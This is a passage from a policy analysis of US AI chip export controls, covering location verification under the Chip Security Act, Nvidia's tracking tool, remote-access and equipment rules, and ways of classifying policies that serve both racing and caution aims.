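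If a location check shows that a chip has reached China, the US can investigate the buyer and cut off further sales, but the chip keeps working. Its new owner can also disconnect it from the internet, after which it stops responding to checks. Officials would then have to work out whether someone had smuggled, retired or broken it. The threat of losing future supplies should deter a cloud company that wants to keep growing, but probably not a shell company that plans to disappear after one large order.

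Location checks also don't reveal when a Chinese company rents a chip over the internet, because the chip can stay where its seller says it is.

### The Chip Security Act

Eight lawmakers from both parties introduced the Chip Security Act in the House on 15 May 2025, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, sponsored the Senate version. The original bill gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification for exported AI chips.

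The July draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) extended this to a year and specified that audits and company certificates would count as well as timed signals. Exporters would have to tell the government if they got credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to the wrong user or showed signs of tampering. The draft also said that nothing in it directs Commerce to require a kill switch (a way to disable a chip remotely) or new location hardware.

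On 26 March 2026, a week after the Super Micro indictment, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by voice vote, according to a Bloomberg Law report that day. Rehman notes that the committee's version still gives Commerce up to a year to impose the requirement. That is longer than the eight-month lead the bill would help protect, although Commerce could act sooner.

Supporters then turned to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. By mid-October the full House had passed its version and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). The Senate version includes the Chip Security Act, along with the AI Overwatch and MATCH Acts, which deal with export approvals and chipmaking equipment. The Korea Times reported in November that the White House was discussing the measures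 with lawmakers but hadn't endorsed them (*US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*).

As of 4 December 2026, the Chip Security Act isn't law. Lau and colleagues report that lawmakers have been circulating revised language for the final defence bill, and that the leaders of both parties in the House support adding chip restrictions. On 3 December the Senate Banking Committee's chairman, Tim Scott, also backed the chip measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). His support makes passage more likely, but what companies have to do will depend on the final text.

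### What Nvidia says it can do

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026, calling the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's staff were much more confident in private. He told MIT Technology Review that their reaction in technical discussions was "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). They never put this in writing, and Nvidia hasn't confirmed it. Foster wants the bill to pass, so his account isn't strong evidence by itself. But he used to design chips, and independent experts interviewed by Reuters agreed that the technology is readily available.

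On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require some overseas AI-focused cloud companies to use Fleet Intelligence, a tracking tool that verifies the location and identity of their chips for Commerce Department audits. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that Nvidia will also visit customers after delivery to check that the chips are still there. Fleet Intelligence already covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips.

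The announcement is strong evidence that some form of tracking is feasible. It is weaker evidence that tracking catches smugglers, because the customers already using the tool may be the ones who aren't smuggling chips. Nvidia hasn't disclosed a start date or any penalties for companies that refuse, as TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports.

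Fleet Intelligence is software that runs on the customer's servers and sends data to a cloud service that Nvidia operates. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that the tool works on three generations of Nvidia chips but offers cryptographic proof of identity only for the newer two. The oldest generation includes the H100. Researchers have already made H100s prove their identity in timed tests, so the lack of this feature for that generation may be due more to product design than to a physical limit.

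A company's policy is also easier to reverse than a law. Nvidia announced the requirement days before Huang had to answer questions in Congress, and it could drop the requirement once the attention fades.

### Why supporters of racing and caution both like it

Scott opened the Senate Banking Committee's December hearing by saying that the US was in a global race and that losing wasn't an option. Elizabeth Warren, the committee's top Democrat, said, "We need to rein in unlimited development of artificial intelligence". Yet both wanted to stop advanced chips from reaching China (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

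Advocacy groups with different priorities can sound even more alike. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund is the political sister organisation of the non-profit that Hendrycks runs, but its *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act* argues mostly from competition with China. It says that the US controls 75 percent of the world's AI supercomputing capacity and China 15 percent, that China needs Western chips to compete, and that the Chinese military uses American chips. It also mentions human rights abuses and chips found in Russian weapons, but not loss of control.

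Dorsey, writing for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, also argues that computing power decides who wins the AI arms race. She stresses that companies could choose how to verify their chips and wouldn't have to hand over customer data. Her account of this choice is simpler than that of Rehman, who reads the committee's text as letting the Commerce Department decide which kinds of checks are acceptable.

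The safety group may have chosen arguments it expects to work in Congress. Someone who fears catastrophe could have other reasons to support location checks, such as keeping large numbers of chips away from terrorists or preparing for an agreement with China. But if lawmakers hear only about competition, they are likely to write a bill that ignores these other goals.

Some people oppose the bill because they want to win the same race. In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman compares the bill to a 1998 law that put American commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by selling satellites without American parts. He fears that chip buyers will turn to China, and notes that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier.

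The comparison fits an export ban better, because location checks don't ban any sales. Still, customers with a choice might prefer chips that don't report their location to the US government. The July 2025 draft therefore lets the Commerce Department waive the requirements, under certain conditions, if foreign chips become plentiful enough to undermine them.

### Could tracking make chips less secure?

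The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law objected to the bill as introduced because a tracking mechanism would give hackers something new to attack. Chipmakers sell the same chips to American hospitals, banks and armed forces, so a flaw could reveal the location of sensitive systems or let an attacker shut them down. The original bill required officials to study ways to modify smuggled chips, which the center saw as a step towards kill switches.

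It recalls the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the NSA developed in 1993 with built-in access for the government. A researcher found a serious flaw in that access the next year, and hardly anyone used the chip. Nvidia makes a similar argument against kill switches, saying there is no such thing as a good secret backdoor (Export Compliance Daily, 2025).

In *The Chip Security Act*, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund replies that the bill explicitly forbids kill switches and backdoors. But the clause it quotes only bars anyone from reading the bill as requiring mechanisms that hinder a chip, such as a kill switch. It wouldn't stop the government from demanding one under another law.

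A better reply is that a timed check adds far less risk than a remote off switch, because it can use identity features the chips already have and needs to send little more than a signed answer. But a central record of where thousands of chips are would still be an attractive target, whatever method produced it. The July 2025 draft allows Commerce to keep such a record, including the current user of each chip.

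Foster plans to go further next year with a bill that would require advanced chips to verify a licence before they could operate, Infobae reports. This requirement, which resembles a proposal by Hendrycks and colleagues, would stop diverted chips from working. But the cybersecurity objection is strongest against this bill, because anyone who broke the licensing system might be able to shut down many chips at once.

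### More exports, or a registry for an agreement

Location checks could reduce the share of exported chips that are smuggled to China without reducing the number that China gets. Suppose the US is willing to lose 5,000 chips a year to smuggling. If 10 percent of its exports to some region are smuggled, it can approve 50,000 chips a year. If location checks cut that share to 2 percent, it can approve 250,000, and 5,000 will still be smuggled.

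The July 2025 draft says that verification could allow more flexible export controls and larger shipments to partner countries, so using it to export more chips isn't a misuse of the policy. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund also wants this, because more countries would build on American technology. Larger shipments would earn American chipmakers more money and spread more computing power around the world, but neither effect makes AI development slower or more careful. Better records might still help officials find the chips later.

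An agreement to limit AI would need much more complete records. Marsh proposes a chip registry, a database of the location and owner of every AI chip above a certain power. The US could start alone by using its intelligence agencies to find foreign data centres, which are large and give off a lot of heat. At home, it could probably use existing legal powers to demand information from companies. Later, it could compare its registry with a Chinese one.

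Marsh is unsure whether export controls are good or bad, but he is confident about the registry. An agreement could collapse if either side suspected the other of hiding chips, and a registry would help ease that suspicion. It wouldn't show what the known chips were doing, so he also wants equipment that lets a data centre run approved models but not train new ones.

| Design choice | Enough to enforce an export ban | Needed for an agreement with China |
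|---|---|---|
| Chips covered | Exported American chips | Chips in both countries, including Chinese-made ones |
| What a check shows | The chip isn't in China | The site and owner of each chip |
| Who holds the data | Nvidia or the Commerce Department | Each side, with a way for the other to check |
| Response to a missing chip | Investigate the buyer | Compare the records with factory output |

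The Chip Security Act covers only chips outside the US, which probably leaves out most of the world's AI computing power if the safety group's figures are right. China would have little reason to accept limits on its own data centres while American ones went unmonitored. Covering chips in the US would also help with ordinary enforcement because, as BISI notes, Chinese companies operating in the US can legally buy the same advanced chips there.

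Chinese-made chips are a growing gap in verification. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund says Huawei can make only 200,000 AI chips a year, but the Townhall figure for the first half of 2026 is already almost three times that. Nvidia's tool can't locate those chips, and no rule about American exports would help locate them. Adding them to a registry would require China's cooperation or good intelligence.

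For an export ban, it may be enough for owners to show that their chips aren't in China, as the think tank CNAS (2025) recommends. CNAS also suggests that sellers notify the government whenever a controlled chip abroad changes owners, which would supply some of the ownership records that a registry needs. But an agreement would still need inspectors, because a timed signal accurate to within 20 miles can't tell two neighbouring data centres apart.

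The choice of who holds the location data may be the hardest to change later. Chinese officials summoned Nvidia in the summer of 2025 to discuss American plans for location tracking and other alleged security risks, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Explores Location Trackers for AI Chips, Official Says* (2025). Those officials are unlikely to trust records on an Nvidia server, and the US would be just as suspicious of records that only Beijing could see. Each country could instead keep its own registry, tell the other how many chips it has at each large site, and let visiting inspectors check a random sample.

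If a fifth of the chips that China declared didn't exist, or a fifth of those at a site were missing from its records, checking a sample of 30 chips would almost certainly reveal it. A secret site would be harder to find. Suppose factories had made 10 million chips and the two registries accounted for 9.7 million. The other 300,000 might be broken, in storage, or training a model that the agreement bans. Both governments would know the size of the gap from the registries, but they would need factory records, intelligence and further inspections to explain it.

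## Controls on chips, chipmaking equipment and rented computing power

Location checks help enforce rules about who may have advanced chips. The rules have changed direction several times since 2022, and American officials have defended both tightening and loosening them as ways to beat China.

The term "compute controls" covers at least four policies. Chip export controls limit who can buy advanced chips, and equipment controls limit who can buy the machines that make them. Remote-access rules limit who can rent computing power in a data centre abroad. Domestic training thresholds require developers to report any model they train with more than a set amount of computation.

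### Whom each control slows

| Control | Mainly slows | Leaves alone |
|---|---|---|
| Chip exports | Chinese AI companies, fairly soon | US labs, and anyone who needs only weak chips |
| Chipmaking equipment | Chinese chipmakers, and the AI companies they supply some years later | US labs, and chips already in China |
| Remote access | Chinese companies that rent abroad, and the data centres that serve them | US labs, and small renters |
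| Domestic training threshold | The largest US developers, slightly | Foreign labs, and smaller models |

The first three controls can widen the US lead without changing American labs' safeguards. They might also speed up those labs when chips are scarce, since a chip that Nvidia can't sell in China may go to an American buyer. The proposed GAIN AI Act would have made chip companies serve US customers first. Nvidia opposed it, and Congress left it out of the 2026 defence bill, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026).

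A domestic threshold doesn't slow China at all. American labs lose some time and privacy, and the government learns which models to worry about, which may lead to better safeguards. The threshold could also make an agreement easier to police, because the US would have records of its own largest training runs.

How much a control slows someone depends on what else they can do. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, models this for companies that withhold AI models, but the reasoning carries over to chips. If someone has several independent routes to a technology, and each succeeds at a constant rate, the rates add up, and the average wait is

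1 / (sum of the rates).

In an invented example, a large Chinese company succeeds in renting chips abroad twice a year on average, in smuggling them once and in buying domestic ones once. Its average wait for chips is a quarter of a year, and a ban on renting raises this to half a year. The same ban would shut out a small company that can only rent. The example illustrates Commey's point that a restriction can delay weak actors more than the strong ones it targets.

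Some military uses of AI need very little compute. *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) notes that Ukraine's armed forces use models about a thousand times smaller than the smallest large language models, on devices with roughly a fourteenth of the power of Nvidia's H200. Training a model on the Chinese dataset Zhousidun to identify radar and missile equipment on US destroyers also takes little compute by the standards of frontier AI. Chip controls may therefore slow the development of China's best general models while barely affecting some of its weapons.

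### Where the rules stand

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted exports of high-end AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules over the next two years. Nvidia designed weaker chips for China to comply with the rules, first the H800 and later the H20. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide system with easy access for close allies, compute quotas for many other countries and controls on exporting some model weights. In May 2025 the Trump administration said it wouldn't enforce the rule. It also blocked H20 sales to China, allowed them again a few months later, and in December 2025 agreed to let Nvidia sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers.

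The conditions on the H200 sales included a third-party review and limits tied to Nvidia's sales to US customers, according to Newsmax's *GOP Rift* (2026), and the US government was to receive 25 percent of the revenue. Lau and colleagues report that by 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. Both companies are now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies.

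An H200 does about as many calculations per second as an H100, though it has more memory. Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling implies that China had about 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If all the approved chips were as powerful as an H200, they would add around 44 percent to that, and a tenfold American advantage would shrink to about sevenfold. But none of them had shipped by May, and Nvidia says it has since halted H200 shipments to China. So the decision has probably helped Chinese labs much less than the licences suggest.

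Chinese companies could also rent computing power abroad. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand joined the top ten importers of advanced AI chips as controls on China tightened. Many data centres there sold computing time to Chinese companies that couldn't legally buy the chips.

BIS restricted remote access to AI chips with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies that are headquartered, or whose parent company is headquartered, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), "significant" means a total processing performance (TPP) of more than 12 million, in one data centre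 or several linked ones. TPP is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is nearly 16,000. The limit is therefore about 750 H100s, the figure that The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) takes from TechCrunch.

The rule exempts the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies use. Data centres that already exceed the limit have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence. Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now also need licences, unless the chips are for American companies that meet reporting requirements. The same document formally abolishes most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights.

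BIS claims that its 2023 rules already prohibited much of this renting. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes earlier BIS advice that providing computing capacity wasn't subject to export rules, which is hard to reconcile with that claim. BIS had also supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, which suggests it doubted it already had it. Data-centre operators may well challenge the rule on these grounds.

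Congress is considering stricter controls in the annual defence bill. The AI Overwatch Act would set two thresholds of chip power. Exporters would need a licence for chips above the lower threshold and couldn't sell chips above the higher one to China at all. Congress could also block individual licences by joint resolution, much as it can with arms sales. The president could veto such a resolution, so stopping a sale he wanted would normally take two-thirds of both houses.

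One version of the bill set a two-year ban on the best chips. Senators cut this to 18 months in July, according to a news report republished in *Tech* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026). The version lawmakers circulated in November would make the ban permanent and also ban remote access to those chips. The Korea Times reports that the White House added provisions on overseas data centres.

The MATCH Act would press allies to stop selling chipmaking equipment to China and, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*, to stop servicing the equipment China already has. The US doesn't control this supply alone, since the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, come from the Dutch company ASML. A factory can't easily keep such complex machines running without the manufacturer's parts and engineers.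 Allied suppliers that refused to comply could face wider American controls, so the act might do more diplomatic harm than a ban on Nvidia's own sales.

### Two ways to win the same race

Brian Mast and David Sacks disagree about the AI Overwatch Act, but both claim to be helping America win. Mast, the House Foreign Affairs chairman and the bill's sponsor, says chip sales are about "the future of military warfare". Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, endorsed a post saying the bill would handicap Trump's ability to position the US against China.

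The argument for tight controls has three premises:

1. The best AI models need a great deal of compute.
2. China can't make enough good chips to replace the ones it can't buy.
3. The US can stop most of its chips from reaching Chinese companies by other routes.

If all three are true, controls keep Chinese models behind American ones.

The argument for selling has four:

1. China will build a strong chip industry if it can't buy American chips.
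2. If it can buy them, Chinese chipmakers will sell less and improve more slowly.
3. Countries that depend on American chips will keep using American software and services, and the revenue will pay for better American chips.
4. These gains are worth more to the US than the extra computing power is worth to China.

People who dispute the first premise for tight controls usually cite DeepSeek. It trained its V3 and R1 models on H800s, the weaker chips that Nvidia had designed to comply with US rules. Its success shows that a company can do a lot with somewhat weaker Nvidia chips, but doesn't show that it could have done the same without any. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) presents supporters of controls with a dilemma: either the ban worked and DeepSeek didn't need American chips, or the ban failed and DeepSeek got them illegally. Neither option accounts for the H800s, which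 were American chips that Nvidia could at first sell to China legally.

Chinese labs seem to be learning to use compute more efficiently. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) finds that after the 2022 controls, Chinese research shifted towards compressing models and running them more efficiently. The paper doesn't show that the controls caused the shift, which might have happened anyway as more people used AI. Even with these methods, DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind in CAISI's tests. That fits the view that compute still matters, but it doesn't show how far behind DeepSeek would have been without the controls.

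China's own chip supply is harder to judge. Huawei's shipments nearly doubled in a year, but Townhall's figure of 572,000 for half a year doesn't measure how powerful the chips are. If each did half as much work as an H100, which is only an assumption, they would equal 286,000 H100s, or about a third of the American chips that Commerce had approved for China. On that assumption, China's fast-growing chip industry still couldn't replace American chips for a country that wanted as many as it could get.

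Beijing's protection also helped Huawei grow, though supporters of chip sales blame American controls. In 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the US wanted Chinese developers to "get addicted to the American technology stack". Phenomenal World reports that the remark angered Chinese officials, who told companies not to buy Nvidia's H20 chip, and that China's internet regulator banned purchases of all Nvidia chips a few weeks later. The case for selling to China is weakest on this point, because a government that doesn't want to depend on American chips can refuse them even when the US is willing to sell. This matters less for sales to countries that can't make their own chips.

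Chinese companies probably still wanted American chips, since Commerce later approved large orders from them. If Beijing lets them buy, the choice between the two arguments depends heavily on the time frame. In the next table, Chinese chip output starts at 10 units and doubles every year if the US sells nothing. If the US sells 20 units a year, Chinese output grows by only 50% a year, because local chipmakers have fewer customers. All the numbers are invented, though Huawei's recent growth is close to the faster rate.

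| Year | China's new chips without US sales | China's new chips with US sales | Total so far without sales | Total so far with sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 30 | 10 | 30 |
| 2 | 20 | 35 | 30 | 65 |
| 3 | 40 | 43 | 70 | 108 |
| 4 | 80 | 54 | 150 | 161 |
| 5 | 160 | 71 | 310 | 232 |

If the US sells chips to China, China has more chips in total for the first four years, and fewer after that, than it would without the sales. Someone who expects the most important AI systems within three years should oppose sales, while someone who expects a contest lasting decades might favour them, even if both care only about beating China. The long-term case for sales depends on China's own chip production continuing to double, which equipment controls are meant to prevent.

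The two sides also disagree about what winning means. Supporters of tight controls mostly want better models than China's, while supporters of sales often want most of the world to run on American technology. BIS adopts both goals in its press release on the remote-access rule, where it promises to promote American technology abroad while keeping sensitive parts of it from adversaries.

Neither banning chip sales nor allowing them is racing just because its supporters want to win. A ban doesn't require American labs to go faster or take more risk. Allowing sales could speed up AI in both countries if the revenue pays for better chips, and it means accepting some military risk. It can therefore be racing if the purpose is to stay ahead, but it is ordinary commerce if the purpose is Nvidia's profits or the government's 25 percent. Phenomenal World attributes much of the change in US policy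 to commercial interests, because American technology companies need new markets.

### Controls as a form of caution

People who worry mainly about harm have three reasons to support chip controls. If chips are hard to get, fewer companies can train frontier models, so fewer can make a catastrophic mistake. A wider lead might give American labs more time for safety work, if they use it that way. And the US can offer to relax the controls in return for an agreement, for instance by allowing sales only of chips with built-in verification.

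The last reason assumes that China wants American chips. It gets weaker as Huawei improves, and it would mostly disappear if Congress made the ban permanent, because a president can't easily trade away a ban written into law. Members of Congress who like the AI Overwatch Act because it restricts the president may therefore be giving up some leverage in negotiations.

There are also cautious reasons to oppose controls. Marsh points out that they encourage smuggling, and smuggled chips would be hard to count if the US and China later agree to limit AI. Controls also encourage China to build a separate supply chain that future American controls won't reach. Beijing has denounced the three bills as turning trade and technology into weapons, and a more hostile China may take more risks to catch up.

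Controls might even increase the number of people with powerful models. Companies that are short of chips have more reason to use models that anyone can download and improve. Jin and colleagues measured how often developers copied open-source language-model projects to work on them, around the time of major US policy events. Weekly copies per project rose by 0.143 among projects associated with China, compared with 0.012 among American ones. The difference is suggestive but small in absolute terms, about one extra copy per project every eight weeks. Both countries also encouraged open-source AI before the controls, so Chinese companies might have published their models anyway. If the controls did contribute to this publishing, they worked against the first cautious reason for having them, because nobody can take back a published model.

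### Why AI Futures is divided

Marsh says that opinions on chip controls vary within AI Futures. He has doubts himself because the controls help one strategy and harm another. Keeping chips from China is useful if the US ends up building a lead and using it for safety work, especially if powerful AI arrives soon. But if the US ends up negotiating, smuggled and Chinese-made chips make an agreement harder to reach.

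Two people with nearly the same beliefs can reach opposite conclusions about chip controls. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20 percent with an agreement and 40 percent without one, and an agreement has a 30 percent chance of happening. The overall risk is then 34 percent. Suppose also that chip controls reduce the risk without an agreement to 38 percent but make an agreement less likely. If the chance of an agreement falls to 25 percent, the overall risk drops to 33.5 percent. If it falls to 20 percent, the overall risk rises to 34.4 percent. Nobody can forecast diplomacy accurately enough to tell these cases apart.

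Marsh finds equipment controls "somewhat more promising". The main weakness of a chip ban is that it gives Chinese chipmakers more customers, and an equipment ban addresses this by making it harder for them to supply those customers. He likes equipment controls best when the US also relaxes export controls on chips whose location can be verified. China would then get less of its compute from chips that only its government can count and more from chips that inspectors could find.

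This combination doesn't fit either side of the debate in Congress, where the same lawmakers tend to support both the MATCH Act and a ban on chip sales. It would also give China more compute in the near future, which is a serious drawback if powerful AI is only a few years away. Equipment controls have their own version of the dependence problem, because China may respond by making its own chipmaking machines. Marsh thinks this could outweigh the delay in the long run.

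### Why a domestic threshold is different

In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers to report to the government when they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. They had to describe the training, how they protected the weights and the results of their safety tests. He cited the danger that AI might help people carry out cyberattacks or make weapons of mass destruction. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

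A cluster of 100,000 H100s, running at 40 percent of its maximum speed, would reach 10²⁶ operations in about a month. The 750 or so chips that the remote-access rule still lets a data centre rent to Chinese companies would take almost eleven years. The rules measure similar things, but an American lab above the domestic threshold had to file a report and could continue, while a data centre above the remote-access limit can't get more chips for its Chinese customers unless BIS grants a licence.

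The two kinds of rule attract different supporters because they burden different groups. The domestic threshold burdened American labs and required nothing of China. It was a mild form of caution, and people who mainly wanted speed had reason to dislike it. An export ban burdens Chinese labs and American chipmakers, but it leaves American labs unrestricted and may get them more chips. People who want to beat China can support it without accepting any limit on AI development at home.

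Gupta and Reddie think both kinds of rule rely too much on compute, since a small system built for targeting can be more dangerous than an enormous model. They also argue that US policy never defined the harm that chip controls were supposed to prevent, which made it easy to turn the H200 decision into a negotiation about revenue and competitiveness. They would rather test what systems can do. But a government can test only the models it can get hold of, and the US can't usually demand access to an unreleased Chinese model, though it can refuse to sell chips to China.

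Falling compute needs also affect the two kinds of rule differently. The compute needed to match a given model halves every eight months, so two years later a developer could match a 10²⁶-operation model with an eighth of the computation and wouldn't have to report it. An export ban stays effective longer as a way to stay ahead, because a tenfold American advantage in compute is still tenfold if both countries learn the same methods. But if the ban is meant to keep others from gaining a particular dangerous ability, it has the same problem as the domestic threshold, because that ability takes fewer chips every year.

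## Ways of classifying a policy that serves two aims

A ban on chip exports to China can count as racing, caution or both, depending on whether you look at what officials say about it, who voted for it, what its text says or what it does. People who argue about such measures often use different methods without noticing. Diplomats had a similar problem classifying weapons almost a century ago.

### Offensive and defensive weapons in 1932

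The World Disarmament Conference opened in Geneva in February 1932 with about 60 states. Many delegates hoped to ban the weapons that mainly served attack and leave each country the means to defend itself. In April they asked committees of experts to pick out the weapons that were most specifically offensive, most effective against national defence or most threatening to civilians.

The experts couldn't agree on which weapons were offensive. Britain and the US, which had large surface fleets, considered submarines offensive and battleships defensive, while countries with weaker fleets tended to think the opposite. Germany, which wasn't allowed tanks under the Treaty of Versailles, called all tanks offensive, but Britain objected only to the heaviest. Each country's list would have weakened its rivals more than itself. Germany walked out in October 1933, and the conference ended the next year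 without a treaty.

In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), the political scientist Robert Jervis explained why the distinction matters. A security dilemma arises when the steps one state takes to feel safer make other states less safe. Jervis argued that its severity depends on whether attack is easier than defence and whether outsiders can tell which one a state is preparing for. If attack is easier and nobody can tell the difference, even peaceful states arm themselves as aggressors would. If outsiders can tell, peaceful states can recognise each other, get early warning of an aggressor and agree to ban offensive weapons.

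Jervis thought outsiders could sometimes tell a defensive weapon from an offensive one. A purely defensive weapon keeps an enemy out but can't enter the enemy's territory. A fortress comes close to this. But most weapons can be used for both attack and defense, and Jervis quoted the Spanish diplomat Salvador de Madariaga, who said a weapon was offensive or defensive "according to which end of it you are looking at". A peaceful state may also need offensive weapons to retake lost land or help an ally.

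Fortifications can also help an attacker. Germany's fortifications facing France let it send most of its army against Poland in 1939. Lab security is the closest equivalent in AI. It doesn't directly harm anyone abroad, but it lets a lab race without fear that spies will steal its work.

One test for AI measures, based on Jervis's reasoning, is whether a government that only wanted to win would adopt them anyway. Such a government would certainly protect its labs from theft, so Beijing can learn nothing about how careful Washington is from better security at American labs. It would be much less willing to let Chinese inspectors count the chips in American data centres, so if Washington offered to allow that, Beijing would learn a lot about its caution.

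The comparison with weapons fails in two ways. First, a tank endangers the enemy, but an AI system that escapes control endangers its builder too, so even a government set on winning has some reason for caution. Second, the delegates in Geneva were mostly sorting hardware that already existed, whereas a government writing a rule on AI testing can still change who sees the results.

### What officials say a policy is for

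The simplest method is to classify a policy by the aims officials state for it. A measure counts as racing if they say it will keep the country ahead, and as caution if they say it will prevent harm. Racing is defined partly by motive, so any classification needs some evidence about aims to separate racing from ordinary commerce.

Classifying a policy by its stated aim works best when that aim matches what the policy requires. For example, President Biden justified his 2023 reporting order by the danger of misuse, and the order burdened only American labs.

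Classifying a policy by its declared aim does not work for the government's AI testing office. When the Trump administration turned the AI Safety Institute into CAISI, the declared aim moved from caution towards racing, but the core tests for weapons risks stayed much the same.

Classifying policies by their declared aims can also put opposite policies in the same category. Brian Mast and David Sacks took opposite sides in a dispute over chip sales, but both claimed to be helping America win.

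*The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, suggests writing a clear and specific purpose into the text of a rule. This would help later readers notice when the rule no longer serves that purpose. But a law can list two purposes without ranking them, and its drafters may have had a third purpose that they didn't state.

### Who supports it

Another method is to call a measure dual-purpose if people from both camps support it. The economist Bruce Yandle described how such coalitions work in a 1983 article, *Bootleggers and Baptists*. Both groups supported laws against selling alcohol on Sundays, the Baptists because they objected to drinking and the bootleggers because they sold more when legal shops were closed. The Baptists supplied a respectable argument for the laws, and neither group had to win the other over to its own reasons.

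Groups that want the same rule may still want different versions of it. The 1977 amendments to the US Clean Air Act are a well-known case. Environmentalists wanted less sulphur in the air. Eastern producers of high-sulphur coal wanted to keep their customers, who could have met a simple emissions limit by burning cleaner coal from the West. The resulting rules in effect made new power plants install scrubbers, which remove sulphur from smoke, even if they burned clean coal. That gave the plants less reason to buy Western coal.

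The people who want to beat China and the people who fear catastrophe both resemble the Baptists, because both claim to serve the public, though they disagree about how to do it. The bootleggers are the companies that profit from a particular version of a rule. For example, a large lab may benefit from a secret testing framework that its smaller competitors can't read.

Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, describe such coalitions more favourably. They borrow the term "incompletely theorized agreement" from constitutional law, where it means agreeing on what to do without agreeing on why. They credit such agreements with helping to make the Universal Declaration of Human Rights possible. They think the approach suits cases where a practical problem is urgent and nobody is likely to settle the underlying dispute soon.

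They wrote about a different divide, between researchers concerned with present harms such as biased algorithms and those concerned with more advanced AI in the future. Both groups want AI to be developed responsibly. Supporters of racing and supporters of caution may want to do opposite things with a lead, so their agreements will probably break down sooner than agreements between the two groups of researchers.

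Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren, for example, could vote for the same chip bill without settling whether the US should race on AI.

Stix and Maas also list ways such agreements go wrong:

- They can be brittle, because nobody has worked out where the agreement ends. Supporters of chip tracking might split as soon as it works, if some want to use it to export more chips and others to prepare a treaty.
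- They can be too vague to guide anyone. Both camps could support "responsible AI development", but a certification scheme with named safety tests would show whether they really agree.
- They can end a discussion too early. Two camps that quickly settle on tracking exported chips may never ask whether controls on chipmaking equipment would suit both of them better.

Classifying a policy by counting its supporters doesn't work for compute controls, because the racing and caution camps each include both supporters and opponents. Under this method, both the ban and its repeal count as dual-purpose.

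### What the text covers

A third method is to read the law. Congress and the states have introduced hundreds of AI bills, so researchers have started using software to read them. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) scores policies on five subjects: national security, safety and security, industrial policy, antitrust, and civil and human rights.

They interviewed 24 experts and wrote definitions of 31 topics, such as export controls or testing requirements. Their program cuts each document into overlapping passages of 200 words. It then uses a language model to turn every passage and every topic definition into a long list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculates how similar the lists are. For each topic it keeps only the best-matching passage. The score for a subject is a weighted average:

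score = (weight of topic 1 × best match for topic 1) + (weight of topic 2 × best match for topic 2) + …

National security, for example, has six topics. Military uses and critical infrastructure each count for 20 percent, and export controls, espionage, cyber defence, and coordination with allies and other agencies each count for 15 percent.

Carvão and colleagues first chose 91 policies and assigned each to one of five subjects. The program gave its highest score to the assigned subject in 73 cases. The team then ran the program on 883 US documents from AGORA, a collection of AI laws and policies at Georgetown University. AGORA labels documents by content, using 78 tags. The team could match only 29 of those tags to its five subjects, and it spot-checked the results by hand. Neither the tags nor the subjects include a category for racing or caution.

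Their main finding is that AI policies mix subjects. On average, the documents they had assigned to safety and security scored slightly higher on national security than on safety and security. The next table gives their scores for parts of President Trump's AI Action Plan that resemble the four measures.

| Recommendation in the AI Action Plan | National security | Safety and security | Industrial policy |
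|---|---|---|---|
| Build high-security data centres | 54.7 | 44.4 | 49.3 |
| Put the government at the forefront of evaluating frontier models | 53.6 | 46.2 | 43.2 |
| Build an AI evaluations ecosystem | 47.2 | 48.5 | 53.1 |
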